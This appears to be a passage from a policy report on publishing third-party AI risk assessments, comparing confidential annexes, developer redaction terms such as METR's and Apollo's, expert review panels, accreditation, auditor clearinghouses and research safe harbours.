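Some material, such as a set of weapons questions with correct answers, should stay secret long after a developer has repaired its model. The assessor can put this material in a separate annex for a few vetted readers and publish the rest. A well-designed public version describes what the annex contains and makes sense without it, unlike a report with passages deleted.

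Recipients of the annex need a system for protecting it. METR, for example, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The assessor can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. If the annex comes out five years later, readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original.

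An AI annex should be easier to share than the full bird flu papers were, because it usually has fewer legitimate readers: the developer, one or two government institutes and perhaps a few laboratories that want to repeat the test. An annex held by a federal agency might need protection from public records requests, but Congress should limit that protection to the annex. If the protection covered the whole report, an agency could withhold harmless conclusions along with the dangerous details.

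Whoever decides what goes into an annex can abuse it by moving embarrassing evidence there. An assessor that decides alone has little reason to do this. If the developer decides, readers need to know what it removed and whether that material mattered.

### METR's terms for confidential evidence

In its spring 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR prepared a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the disclosures. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it contested cuts only when it had relatively strong reasons, because it needed good working relationships, and that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

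METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 14 October, describes a new approach. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

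METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is more useful than a general statement that some material is missing, but some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see.

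Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The choice of wording involved no dangerous detail, but only someone with access to the private report could have noticed the difference.

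Anthropic has since promised tighter limits on its own power over publication. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had a broader right to redact the November report, perhaps because that assessment began under an earlier agreement. Later reports will show whether the narrower categories make much difference.

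OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

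A legislature could apply similar terms to a government reviewer. Officials could remove only the things on a short list and could not veto the report. The assessor could tell readers how much the cuts mattered. The hardest cases would involve classified information, since officials might claim that even a description of the cut was secret.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing only the conclusion is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, points out that developers find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed safety information with competitors, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents. Published evidence also lets outside scientists join the discussion and lets everyone judge whether an assessor is competent. Cotra accepts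 that some redaction is unavoidable. The Hugging Face report described its methodology but didn't include the investigators' prompts or code.

### Confidential review by independent experts

An assessor or developer can also ask an outsider to read the full evidence and publish a short opinion on it. METR did this for Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers without access to the private report can therefore learn that a knowledgeable outsider checked the main conclusion and agreed with it, but disagreed about something important.

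Large drug trials use a similar arrangement. A committee of independent experts sees confidential results while the trial is running and tells the sponsor whether to continue, usually without revealing the figures. The committee's opinion is useful because its members don't work for the sponsor and agree on their rules before they see any results.

For AI, such a panel could warn the pathogen team before publication that one of its prompts was more dangerous than it looked. It could also settle arguments between a developer and an assessor over redactions. Such arguments are likely because, as one of Reuters' sources explained, information that developers consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. The panel would tell the public whether it agreed with each cut, without revealing the content.

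A panel of five experts who each spend 20 hours on a report would need 100 hours, five times as many as the assumed government review. That would be feasible for a few important reports a year but not for every benchmark. Finding neutral members would be harder, since people who understand the leading models have often worked for the companies that make them or expect to. The panel's advice needn't be binding, but an assessor who ignored it and turned out to be wrong would have trouble defending the decision.

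### Accredited assessors with a right to publish

A legislature could use accreditation to protect assessors, although accreditation usually adds to the government's power over them. A statute could give accredited assessors the right to publish their conclusions, prevent contracts from taking away that right, and bar agencies from revoking accreditation because they dislike a finding. Assessors would still have to protect trade secrets and weapons methods. Legislators could add these protections to the FRONTIER Act without much difficulty, because it already requires the developer to publish a redacted report. The assessor could then publish its own version if the developer's redactions misled readers.

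Financial auditing also has a remedy for silent exits. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, along with any recent disagreement over the accounts. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with that description, and file the letter publicly. A similar rule for AI would have prevented any company from leaving METR's spring pilot unnoticed.

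None of this helps much if developers hire lenient assessors. A Federation of American Scientists proposal, written by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, therefore calls for a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new ones. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose the firm they expected to be most lenient.

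Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight partly because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse. An administration that wanted lenient reports could try to influence the accreditation standards or the assignments without censoring any reports. Random assignment among qualified firms would make this harder. Because the fee is opt-in, a company that dislikes the system could also stay out.

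Congress has considered neutral assignment before. In 2010, just after investors had lost enormous sums on badly rated securities, the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that banks could no longer shop for the best rating. But the final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

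A clearinghouse would most help assessors who need inside access. They would worry less about losing the next contract over a harsh report, because the developer wouldn't choose who got that contract. Neutral assignment doesn't determine what assessors may publish, so a clearinghouse would work best alongside a statutory right to publish. University teams that test public models could carry on without joining.

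### Safe harbours

Those university teams mainly need protection from account bans and lawsuits. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules, such as leaving other users' data alone and telling the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

Security researchers already have limited legal protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and testing an AI system for political bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

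Klyman and colleagues asked Congress in 2024 to fill part of this gap by adding AI to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill included a safe harbour for social media research but probably didn't cover the main AI platforms. They also wanted the Defense Department's planned AI bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security weaknesses. They expected that voluntary promises wouldn't be enough, because several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their practices until the government made them.

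Researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the exemption, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the copyright law. An effective safe harbour would therefore have to restrict account closures as well as lawsuits.

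Some bug bounty programmes forbid researchers to publish a flaw until the company agrees. A safe harbour with that condition would require the company's approval instead of the government's. Letting researchers publish after a fixed 30 days would give the developer a chance to repair the model without giving it a veto. A safe harbour can't prevent a careless assessor from publishing a working attack, but it can give assessors a reason to report the attack privately first.

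### The options compared

Several of these measures could apply to the same report. The pathogen team could test the chatbots under a safe harbour, send its prompts to the five developers, ask an expert to check the draft and publish the failure rates at once. It could then put the most dangerous prompts in a permanent annex and release the others after 30 days. The developers would have time to make repairs, and a government scientist could warn the team about a danger it had missed, but nobody outside the team could block the report.

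The table compares the options separately. The entries are judgements based on the designs described above, not measurements.

| Option | Danger prevented | Delay | Scope for suppression | Cost | Who could still publish freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for all assessments, silence means refusal | Potentially the most, if reviewers spot the danger | Weeks to indefinite | Very high | High | Assessors abroad |
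| Approval for weapons and attack methods only, silence means consent | Most dangerous details that authors recognise and submit | Days to weeks, longer if a court agrees | Moderate | Low to moderate | Everyone whose report falls outside the category |
| Notice with a seven-day embargo | Some urgent dangers | One week | Low, apart from informal pressure | Low | Everyone, after the week |
| Coordinated disclosure | Most flaws that a developer can repair | Usually 45 to 120 days in software; 14 to 30 could suit AI, for attack details only | Low with a fixed deadline | Low | Everyone, after the deadline |
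| Public report with a confidential annex | Most dangerous details that the assessor recognises | Little | Low if the assessor chooses the cuts | Low | Everyone, except for the annex |
| Developer redaction with the effect disclosed, as in METR's terms | Leaks of trade secrets and some dangerous details | Days to weeks | Moderate: conclusions survive, but evidence may not | Moderate | Assessors without special access |
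| Confidential review by independent experts | Dangers that the experts recognise | Weeks | Low if the advice isn't binding | High per report | Everyone |
| Accredited assessors with a right to publish | Little directly, unless combined with an annex | Little | Low | Moderate | Accredited assessors, and anyone testing public models |
| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | Little directly; fewer lenient audits | Depends on how fast it assigns auditors | Low to moderate, through accreditation and assignment | High | Anyone outside the scheme |
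| Safe harbour | Little directly; more private reporting of flaws | None, or a fixed period for dangerous flaws | Very low | Low | Everyone who follows the research rules |
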